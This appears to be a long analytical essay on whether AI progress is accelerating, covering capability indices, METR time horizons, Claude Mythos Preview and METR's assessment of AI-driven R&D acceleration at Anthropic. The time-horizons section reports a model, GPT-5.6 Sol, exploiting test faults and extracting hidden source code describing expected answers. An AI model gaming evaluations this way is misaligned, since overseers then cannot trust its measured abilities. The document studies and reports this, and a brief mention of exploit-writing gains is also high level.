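In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tests on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. In arithmetic, for example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost every answer wrong, while the largest got many right. Nobody could have predicted this from the small models' scores. If abilities arrived this way, the next model might gain a dangerous one without warning.

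A year later Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They found that most claimed cases of emergent abilities came from scoring rules that gave no partial credit. A model that got four digits of a five-digit sum right scored zero, as did one that wrote nonsense. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, the same models improved smoothly with size. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly, by choosing a harsher scoring rule.

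The scoring rule doesn't explain every apparent jump. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tests, even with partial credit, models stayed at chance until their general error in predicting text fell below a certain level. Some abilities therefore seem to have thresholds, though a steep curve on one test is still poor evidence that the model itself changed abruptly. Even when the number of wrong digits in a model's sums falls smoothly, an accountant can't use a sum until every digit is right.

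### A steady index and a leaping benchmark

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a formula designed for this problem. Each model has an ability θ, and each test question has a difficulty b and a steepness a. In the version that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives for a related mathematics index:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. This barely changes the score when success is very unlikely, but changes it a lot near the middle of the range.

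According to Epoch AI, the best available model's score on this index has risen almost linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a similar rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

By contrast, scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar puzzle environments, jumped within months. The best score in March 2026 was 0.5 percent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the benchmark's neutral harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, calling the model "a meaningful step change".

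The two results are compatible. Going from 0.5 to 62.7 percent multiplies the odds of success by about 335. The index trend rises by about seven points in six months, so steady progress would produce the whole change if each point multiplied the odds by 2.3. The table shows the intermediate scores in that case.

| Months after March | Rise in the index | Score on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 0.5% |
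| 1 | 1.2 points | 1.3% |
| 2 | 2.3 points | 3.4% |
| 3 | 3.5 points | 8% |
| 4 | 4.7 points | 19% |
| 5 | 5.8 points | 39% |
| 6 | 7 points | 63% |

This is only one possible explanation. If each point multiplied the odds by 1.5, seven points would have raised the score to just 8 percent, and the rest of the increase would have to come from an improvement specific to this kind of puzzle.

The result is harder to interpret because scores depend on the harness. Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same benchmark with a harness that other developers can't use. Measured in odds, changing the harness made more difference than the six months of progress before it, though odds are very sensitive to small errors when scores are this close to 100 percent. A model that learns to manage its own notes without special software could therefore appear to leap ahead on the neutral harness.

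A benchmark can also register almost no further progress once scores approach its maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100 percent on a test of software attacks. Following one benchmark at a time therefore makes progress seem to come in sudden bursts, each followed by a plateau. An index can link old tests to new ones, but only if people keep writing harder tests.

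### The change of pace in 2024

Growth in the index has clearly sped up once. By Epoch AI's first estimate, the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. In the later analysis, reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, improved by about 14 points a year, compared with about 6 for earlier models without this step.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of AI ability and checked how well each predicted later scores. The curves included a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. On three of the measures, a separate straight line for each kind of model predicted best. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data are not enough to determine the exact rate of growth.

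The reasoning models also started from a higher level, with a trend line 4.7 points above the older models' line when they first appeared in September 2024. That gap equals roughly nine months of progress at the older rate, which is tiny compared with the jumps AI Impacts counted in past technologies, all worth at least ten years of progress. The change in slope mattered much more, because models that gain 14 points a year instead of 6 gain an extra 16 points in two years.

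The fourth measure, the WeirdML test, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this test and can't use other tools. Epoch AI suggests as an explanation that developers hadn't trained models for such conditions, but it also had only about a year of earlier data. The three measures that did show acceleration draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can use the results for training. Progress may have been steadier on tasks that are harder to check.

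### Time horizons

METR's time horizons for software tasks, measured at a 50 percent success rate, resemble the last column of the ten-step example. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the main results, from which the doubling times can be calculated.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
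| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons doubled every 7 months before 2024 and have doubled every 3.5 months since, an increase from about threefold to about tenfold growth a year. It notes that the capabilities index also sped up in early 2024. The two measures rely partly on similar kinds of task, so they are not fully independent.

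The last row of the table is too uncertain to establish the further acceleration it appears to show. METR gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and one of its researchers called the measurement "extremely noisy". The doubling time since GPT-5 would have lengthened to about eight months at the low end of that interval and shrunk to about six weeks at the high end.

Measured progress also depends on the success rate required. In the ten-step example, a model's horizon for 80 percent success is about a third of its horizon for 50 percent. For Opus 4.6, the 80 percent horizon is about one hour, roughly a twelfth of its 50 percent horizon. It must therefore fail at some short tasks while succeeding at some very long ones, so its errors don't accumulate evenly with length. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that the 80 percent figures show little or no recent acceleration,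 so an employer who needs dependable work would have seen steadier progress than the famous 50 percent chart shows.

The tasks are too short to measure newer models well. The longest takes a person about 30 hours, and the set cannot establish an upper limit for a model that completes nearly all of them. Cheating also makes measurement difficult. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

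Even a precisely measured horizon might not predict how well a model does ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR had estimated a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours for a model released eight months earlier. This comparison is a good reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do a day and a half of anyone's job, though it doesn't show that METR made a mistake, because the tasks differ.

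### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026 and available only to selected partners, is the main candidate for a jump by a single model. Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the capabilities index, which includes many unpublished tests. It fitted one straight line to its leading models' scores before a chosen break and another to the scores after it, trying each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the break. The second line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on the break.

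One high score is enough to produce that range, because it affects the new slope more when the break is placed later. Suppose a company's index has been rising by 15 points a year, and its new model scores 8 points more than one released two months earlier, when the trend predicted 2.5. Placing the break at the earlier model gives a new slope of 48 points a year, or 3.2 times the old one. Placing it five months before the new model gives a slope of about 28 points a year, or 1.9 times the old one.

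That score also fits three different accounts of what happened. Only scores from later models can distinguish them, as the table shows for a model released six months later.

| What happened | Expected gain over the model before the high score |
|---|---|
| The high score was a measurement error, and the old trend continues | 10 points |
| A single jump, followed by the old pace | 15.5 points |
| A new trend of 28 points a year | 22 points |

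Measurement error is a serious possibility, because few of Anthropic's tests were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's score precisely. Anthropic warned that the error bars were large, that another reasonable choice of tests could change the result, and that the faster pace might not continue. It attributed the gains it could identify to research by humans, but has not published the details.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd offers four explanations for the Anthropic model's score. It might be a fluke. Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power, bringing progress forward in a way it couldn't keep repeating. The model cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was much larger. AI might be learning general skills for long tasks, in which case fast progress would continue. Or AI might already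 have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd thinks the first two are the most plausible.

Mythos Preview doesn't stand out on the public index. Epoch AI has not listed a score, but Todd cites an outside estimate of about 161 and says it is probably slightly too high. That is slightly above the early April trend of about 159.5 and within Epoch AI's 90 percent range for the next leading model, which was roughly 157 to 164. The estimate converts Anthropic's own scores to the public scale, so it isn't independent evidence.

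Much of the disagreement therefore probably arises because Anthropic compared the model with its own earlier ones, which had been behind the best in the industry. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 was about two points below the public trend. In June, Claude Fable 5 was half a point above it. Between February and June, Anthropic's best public score rose at a rate of 22 points a year, while the overall trend rose at 14. A company that is catching up can improve faster than the trend without the whole field speeding up.

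Revenue can mislead in the same way. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total increases, combined revenue grows faster even if neither company's growth rate rises.

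The public models released afterward give only weak evidence about whether the trend has become faster. No model on Epoch AI's list beat Fable 5 between June and the end of August, but the list ends just before the release of Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, but that Anthropic's unreleased models point to a lasting acceleration.

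The evidence for a jump is stronger in writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in this area. Anthropic had earlier asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, and it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did far better, though nearly all its successes used the same two flaws. On another test, in which models try to reproduce known flaws from a description, the score rose only from 67 to 83 percent.

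The ten-step example may explain the difference. An exploit requires a chain of steps, and one mistake can ruin it, so a moderate improvement at each step could turn a model that almost never succeeds into one that often does. The danger to people who use the browser would still increase abruptly.

### How much warning the record gives

Since September 2024, extending the index trend would have predicted the next leading model's general ability fairly well. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for early September 2026 was about nine points wide, which is less than eight months of progress at the current rate. This supports Christiano's expectation that somewhat worse systems come before much better ones. No public measure shows a leap from ordinary ability to ability far beyond that of human experts.

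People can have general warning of AI progress without knowing which specific ability will arrive next. In the ARC-AGI-3 example, the score passes 8 percent after three months and reaches 63 percent three months later. If success at a dangerous task rose the same way, a government that waited for 10 percent success would have less than three months before the model succeeded more often than not. It would get more warning by tracking success at each step, or the odds of completing the task, much as the range of early aircraft gave warning of the transatlantic speed record.

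Karnofsky (2025) argues in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that this makes policy difficult. For almost anything a person can do, there is a real chance that AI will soon do it too, so many possible risks cannot yet be observed. Regulating a risk that doesn't exist yet is hard, but by the time researchers understand it thoroughly, it may already be too high.

The record also comes from a period when people directed the research and did much of it. They chose to train reasoning models, and the slope changed. The growth equation shows how little the first year after full automation might reveal. With Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 4.5 index points per doubling of software efficiency, the worked cases, which assume a fixed stock of chips and a first doubling in four months, give these gains:

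| Returns to research (r) | Software gain after one year | Gain on the index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (progress slows) | 7 times | 13 points |
| 1 (steady) | 8 times | 13.5 points |
| 1.2 (mild explosion) | 9 times | 14 points |
| 3 (strong explosion) | 68 times | 27 points |

A strong explosion would be obvious within a year. The other three cases differ by less than two points, well inside the normal scatter around the trend.

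Slower growth in computing power could hide the difference for longer. *METR Time Horizons* argues that companies can't keep expanding their training runs at the recent pace much beyond 2030, and that the newest methods may run out of easy gains sooner. Its writer expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but thinks progress could speed up instead if models become useful enough to accelerate research inside AI companies. If automated research started to help just as growth in computing power slowed, the index could continue along the same straight line while people's share of the work fell towards zero.

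## Evidence from inside the AI laboratories

Public scores don't show who is doing the research, and they leave out models that a company uses but hasn't released. METR studied both at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with records of training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try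 the unreleased models.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were getting better at roughly double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. A year at those two rates would bring the progress that used to take about 16 months or three years, respectively.

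### How METR measured the pace

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to METR, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic seems to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

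Only later models could show whether Claude Mythos Preview's high score in April was the start of a faster trend. METR had scores for three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Their scores made a lasting faster pace look more plausible than a single jump.

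They also made the change look smaller than it had in the spring. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* used roughly the middle of Anthropic's first range to estimate a threefold speed-up, which relied heavily on one model. The estimate fell from 3 to 1.9 as more models arrived, as one would expect if the first score was partly luck.

The confidence interval covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions behind the index. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. If a new model solves a few tasks that no earlier model could, how much better it is depends on how much harder those tasks are, and the scores alone aren't enough to determine that.

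The earlier rate is uncertain too. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Another is that other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, so their scores are a poor guide to its progress. The first explanation doesn't require a large error, since Anthropic's speed-up would also be 1.4 times if its true earlier rate was 36 percent higher than METR measured.

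### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic had published lower numbers over the preceding months, some of them in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks.

| Where the estimate appears | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | Significant, but less than 2 times |
| Anthropic's private version of that report | Just under 2 times |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5 times |
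| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| METR's measurement on the index, November 2026 | 1.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement, November 2026 | About 2 times |

METR's index figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The difference therefore does not imply that either party made a mistake.

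The figures from August are harder to compare with the others because they measure something different. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the company's view that research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The index compares today's progress with past progress. If ideas have become harder to find, the company might have slowed to 80 percent of its old pace without AI. If AI then doubled that slower pace, the index would show a speed-up of only 1.6 times. AI's contribution can therefore be larger than the observed acceleration.

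METR judged that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The private version put the central estimate just under two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. "About two" would tell a reader more about that number than "less than two", though "less than two" is literally true.

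The number two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Zvi quotes a stronger view from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, that Anthropic seems to have already crossed the dramatic-acceleration threshold.

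### Computing power, hiring and AI

METR had Anthropic's internal figures on training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the company's speed-up. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, and the old trend reflects that growth, so compute could have caused an acceleration only by growing faster.

Faster progress must then have come mostly from better methods and data. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress, and that larger training runs and more spending on data account for the rest. If total progress doubled while those other sources continued at their old pace, algorithmic progress must have become about 2.3 to 2.7 times as fast.

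METR's finding covers the computing power used to train models, not to run them. AI systems that help with research also need chips to run on, and METR also had figures on Anthropic's growing use of agents. So a speed-up due to AI is partly due to spending on chips that aren't training the next model. That spending could become a constraint if Anthropic had to choose between running more agents and training larger models.

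More researchers would also speed up progress, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. METR guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on a figure. If progress is now twice as fast and AI supplies 80 percent of the increase, the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

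The timing complicates this estimate. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. If AI's contribution grew during the year, either the other causes faded or the overall pace rose, ending the year above the yearly average of 1.9. A single straight line through the year's scores can't show which happened, though METR did see signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

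METR also had reason to doubt any large acceleration. Progress depends heavily on computing power and meets diminishing returns, so doubling its pace should require a remarkable increase in some other input. According to Zvi, METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial speed-up, which makes it less likely that they saw what they were hoping for.

### Why a twelvefold gain in productivity means so little

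Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls on the company's Slack, where they voted with emoji reactions on how much faster AI made them. In October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's rate of progress.

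Even if all the answers were accurate, a twelvefold gain in employees' productivity could make the company only about twice as fast. Suppose AI speeds up 55 percent of the work needed for a better model by a factor of 12 and doesn't affect the rest, such as waiting for training runs to finish. Work that used to take 100 days now takes just under 50, with 45 for the unaffected part and fewer than 5 for the part AI speeds up. With the earlier sixfold gain, the same calculation gives a speed-up of 1.8, so the doubling in reported productivity would have raised the company's pace by only about a tenth.

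*My picture of the present in AI* makes a similar calculation in stages. It estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the researchers' work, better algorithms also require computing power for experiments, and AI progress has sources other than better algorithms.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to avoid relying on opinions by estimating productivity from the amount of code merged. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to this figure, and in all of them coding agents more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This result assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025. The true gain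 is smaller if AI writes longer programs for the same purpose, or programs nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR gave the results of an internal staff survey little weight because of the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get realistic answers to such questions. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, there are also reasons to doubt the much smaller gains in METR's own survey of 349 technical workers.

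### What Anthropic redacted

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to state its main conclusions and to disclose where they depended on missing evidence. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

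Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

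This is a reasonable argument for withholding a training method. It is weaker for a total such as the growth of the company's research budget, from which a competitor would learn much less about what to do. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the redacted evidence was of each kind.

Zvi infers that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be true, since METR's judgement rests on more than the index. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The redacted evidence could therefore contain as many reasons for doubt as the published evidence.

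McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but cautioned that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its safety policy. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position could want investors to believe that its research is accelerating and regulators to believe that the acceleration is modest, so Anthropic's own figures could be biased in either direction.

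### Why nobody has found a bottleneck

METR looked for anything that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. It saw no evidence of a significant limit on better algorithms, compute for training or experiments, or data. But its understanding of these possible limits changed several times as it got more detailed information, so it isn't confident in the conclusion. Anthropic refused a few of METR's requests and redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't examine the reasoning.

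A more basic reason for caution is that a shortage of computing power may barely show while research labour has only doubled. In the earlier example with a fixed stock of chips, doubling the researchers multiplies effective research effort by 1.33 when chips are hard to replace and by 1.46 when they are easy to replace. With a hundred times as many researchers, the figures are 2 and 30. Researchers inside a company that has roughly doubled its effective workforce could hardly tell which case they are in, although the two lead to very different futures.

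The shortage could also appear sooner than this example suggests. Researchers already compete for chips, and testing an idea may require a long training run even if the experiment takes only an afternoon to set up. METR's finding is good evidence against a hard limit in the next few months, but it doesn't show much about what would happen if AI labour grew a hundredfold.

### The laboratory as an augmented collective

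Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and only a little by making contributions of its own. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now try far more ideas because AI does the implementation. According to McCandlish's summary of METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

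A laboratory that works this way is an augmented collective. If METR's attribution is right, it outperforms the same people working without AI. AI also could not yet run the laboratory alone. The partnership between people and AI is therefore still useful in AI research, though it has mostly ended in chess.

Anthropic's use of its models also resembles Engelbart's programme of using better tools to build better tools, because the models write code, run experiments and help produce their successors. If they do account for most of the speed-up, they have raised the laboratory's rate of improvement, which Engelbart's tools did not do for his team.

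METR's findings suggest that progress can accelerate while humans and machines still work together. Many accounts of takeoff treat this stage as a slow period that ends when machines begin to improve themselves. In May, METR criticised Anthropic's February argument for overlooking the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI fully automates research. Six months later, METR thought that such an acceleration had probably happened.

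This kind of acceleration need not keep growing. Suppose each unit of progress improves the laboratory's AI enough to produce another half unit, which produces another quarter, and so on. The total approaches two units, so the laboratory's pace levels off at twice what it would be without AI. A feedback loop with half the strength it needs to sustain itself could therefore produce the doubling METR observed. If the loop needs to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, as Naam calculates, the speed-up is only 1.1 to 1.25 times. A loop that weak is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that AI causes most of a doubling, but not with its lower estimate of 1.3 times.

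This collective is also private. Zvi quotes the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who stresses that companies have stronger models than the public does and can run them with far more computing power. Suppose the staff use a model for three months before its release. On an index that rises by 14 points a year, they are 3.5 points ahead of the public. If the company's models improve twice as fast and the delay stays the same, their lead grows to 7 points. Even smooth progress inside the company would then reach everyone else in larger steps.

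### Work that Claude leads, and OpenAI's research intern

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of the research its models do with less help. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise the work Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an error in how Claude judges research could affect both the work and the score.

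Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolated this rise and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. The projection depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Assuming the share was 1 percent in February, it will reach 51 percent in February 2027 if it keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months. If the odds instead keep multiplying at the same rate, as they do on an S-shaped curve, it will reach about 92 percent. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and the remaining work may be harder to hand over than the first quarter of the work was.

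The index also fits METR's finding that assistance matters more than autonomy. If the work that Claude now leads used to take 26 percent of employees' time and now takes none, the same people could do about 1.35 times as much. Doubling their output would therefore require AI to help a good deal with the work that people still lead. The true saving is probably smaller, because people have to supervise Claude, and work that was easy to hand over may never have taken much of their time.

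In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the research priorities. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI made the measurements itself, and its other figures show how much depends on the word "direct". Its agents completed fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Help Net Security, a computer security news site, reported in September that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. A system can meet the definition of an intern even if a researcher repeatedly corrects it. Such a system may still save the researcher a lot of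 time, but it is far from a workforce that a company can expand by buying more chips.

### Real research tasks

Naam has analysed data from OpenAI and Google on real research tasks and argues that the length of the tasks AI can handle is growing far more slowly in this work than on benchmarks. If he is right, an index of benchmark scores could start rising twice as fast while the research that matters for building better models hardly speeds up.

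Understanding AI also objects that most benchmarks use well-defined tasks, while a researcher's job includes deciding which questions are worth asking and noticing when a surprising result is really a bug. METR accepts much of this. It limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks and lists the index's focus on verifiable tasks as a reason its estimate might be too high. But it also cites evidence that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, so the index's errors don't always support Naam's argument.

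Naam and METR could both be right, because Naam's data concern how well AI completes tasks, while METR estimated how fast the whole laboratory improves its models. An unreliable AI can still speed up a person. Suppose a task takes a researcher four hours by hand, while setting up an agent and checking its result takes one. If the researcher redoes the task by hand whenever the agent fails, using the agent saves time on average as long as it succeeds more than a quarter of the time.

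| How often the agent succeeds | Researcher's average time per task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 3.2 hours | 1.3 times |
| 80% | 1.8 hours | 2.2 times |
| 95% | 1.2 hours | 3.3 times |

At OpenAI's success rate of 46 percent on short tasks, the gain is modest, which supports Naam. The calculation leaves out partial successes that a researcher can repair, and experiments that nobody would have tried without an agent. These could be a large part of the benefit, judging by the Anthropic researcher's account. They also don't appear in tests of what AI can do alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that another METR study compares the costs of AI agents and people but leaves out people and AI working together.

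Rising reliability has a larger effect than is apparent from the table's first column. An increase from 46 to 80 percent saves the researcher more than an hour per task, and at 95 percent the researcher can reasonably stop checking some of the work. Slow progress on real tasks could therefore continue for some time and still lead to rapid change, but only if reliability first gets that high.

### What each side would need to show

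People who believe that AI is driving a lasting acceleration need to separate its effect from those of hiring and other improvements. The obvious method is to let some researchers use AI and not others. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), this no longer works well with software developers, because some won't work without AI. A laboratory could instead give its newest internal model to randomly chosen teams a month before the rest. This would measure only the new model's benefit over the previous one, but that benefit determines whether the feedback loop is getting stronger.

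They would also have to show that the pace keeps rising. A laboratory that doubled its speed once and then held steady would produce the scores METR has seen so far. If Anthropic makes as much progress in the next year as it would have made in three years at the old rate, and other companies' models show the same change, a one-time speedup will no longer be a plausible explanation.

Naam's side would need results from the newest internal models on real research tasks, with the tasks and the rules about human help kept the same for every model. If the length of the tasks that models could complete still grew slowly while benchmark scores climbed, that would be strong evidence that the index exaggerates the speed-up. Naam would also have to explain what, other than AI and larger training runs, could have made Anthropic's scores rise so much faster.

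Both sides could learn most from how much computing power a laboratory needs to reach a fixed level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples each year. At twice that pace, it would rise ninefold each year. METR has seen Anthropic's historical data on this. Anthropic could publish a yearly figure without revealing its methods, but its competitors would then know how far ahead it was.

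## Surveys and forecasts of how fast takeoff will be

Several well-known forecasters shortened their forecasts within days of METR's report on Anthropic. Forecasts show how people who know the field weigh the models, the precedents and the measurements, though they add no new observations about AI. Researchers have been collecting such judgements about the speed of takeoff since 2012, years before the first large language models.

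### The 2012–2013 survey

In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe a questionnaire they sent to about 550 people in four groups. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They asked people to assume that such a machine would exist some day, and to estimate how likely it was that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years of that point.

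| Group | Replies | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

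Judging by the overall medians, respondents saw little chance of a burst of progress just past the human level. A steady 4.5 percent chance each year would add up to 9 percent after two years and 75 percent after thirty, almost exactly the median answers. Most respondents seem to have thought that the range from an ordinary person to a genius was wide, or that progress would slow within it.

Two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that people who agree to answer questions about general AI almost certainly take it seriously already, and says Müller and Bostrom noted this problem themselves. The thirty-year answers fit this objection, since the figure is 75 percent when the large and enthusiastic general-AI group is weighted by its size, but 64 percent when the four groups' medians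 are averaged equally.

The objection weakens the two-year answers much less. The median estimate of the chance of a rapid takeoff was only 15 percent, and if the sample leaned towards enthusiasts, a more typical sample would probably have given a lower figure.

A more serious problem is that few respondents knew what kind of machine they were forecasting. When asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, 48 percent picked cognitive science, 40 percent neural networks and 36 percent large datasets. Neural networks trained on enormous datasets have since produced most of the progress. Someone who expected engineers to work out human thinking piece by piece had good reason to expect slow progress after human-level AI, but that reason doesn't apply to systems that improve with more training.

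### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has put similar questions to researchers who publish at the main machine-learning conferences. In one question, respondents say how likely they think it is that an argument for an intelligence explosion is "broadly correct". The argument begins with AI systems doing nearly all research and development, so that improvements in AI speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares the answers from three surveys. The table gives the median answers, with the number of people who answered each question in brackets.

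| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the explosion argument broadly correct? | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |
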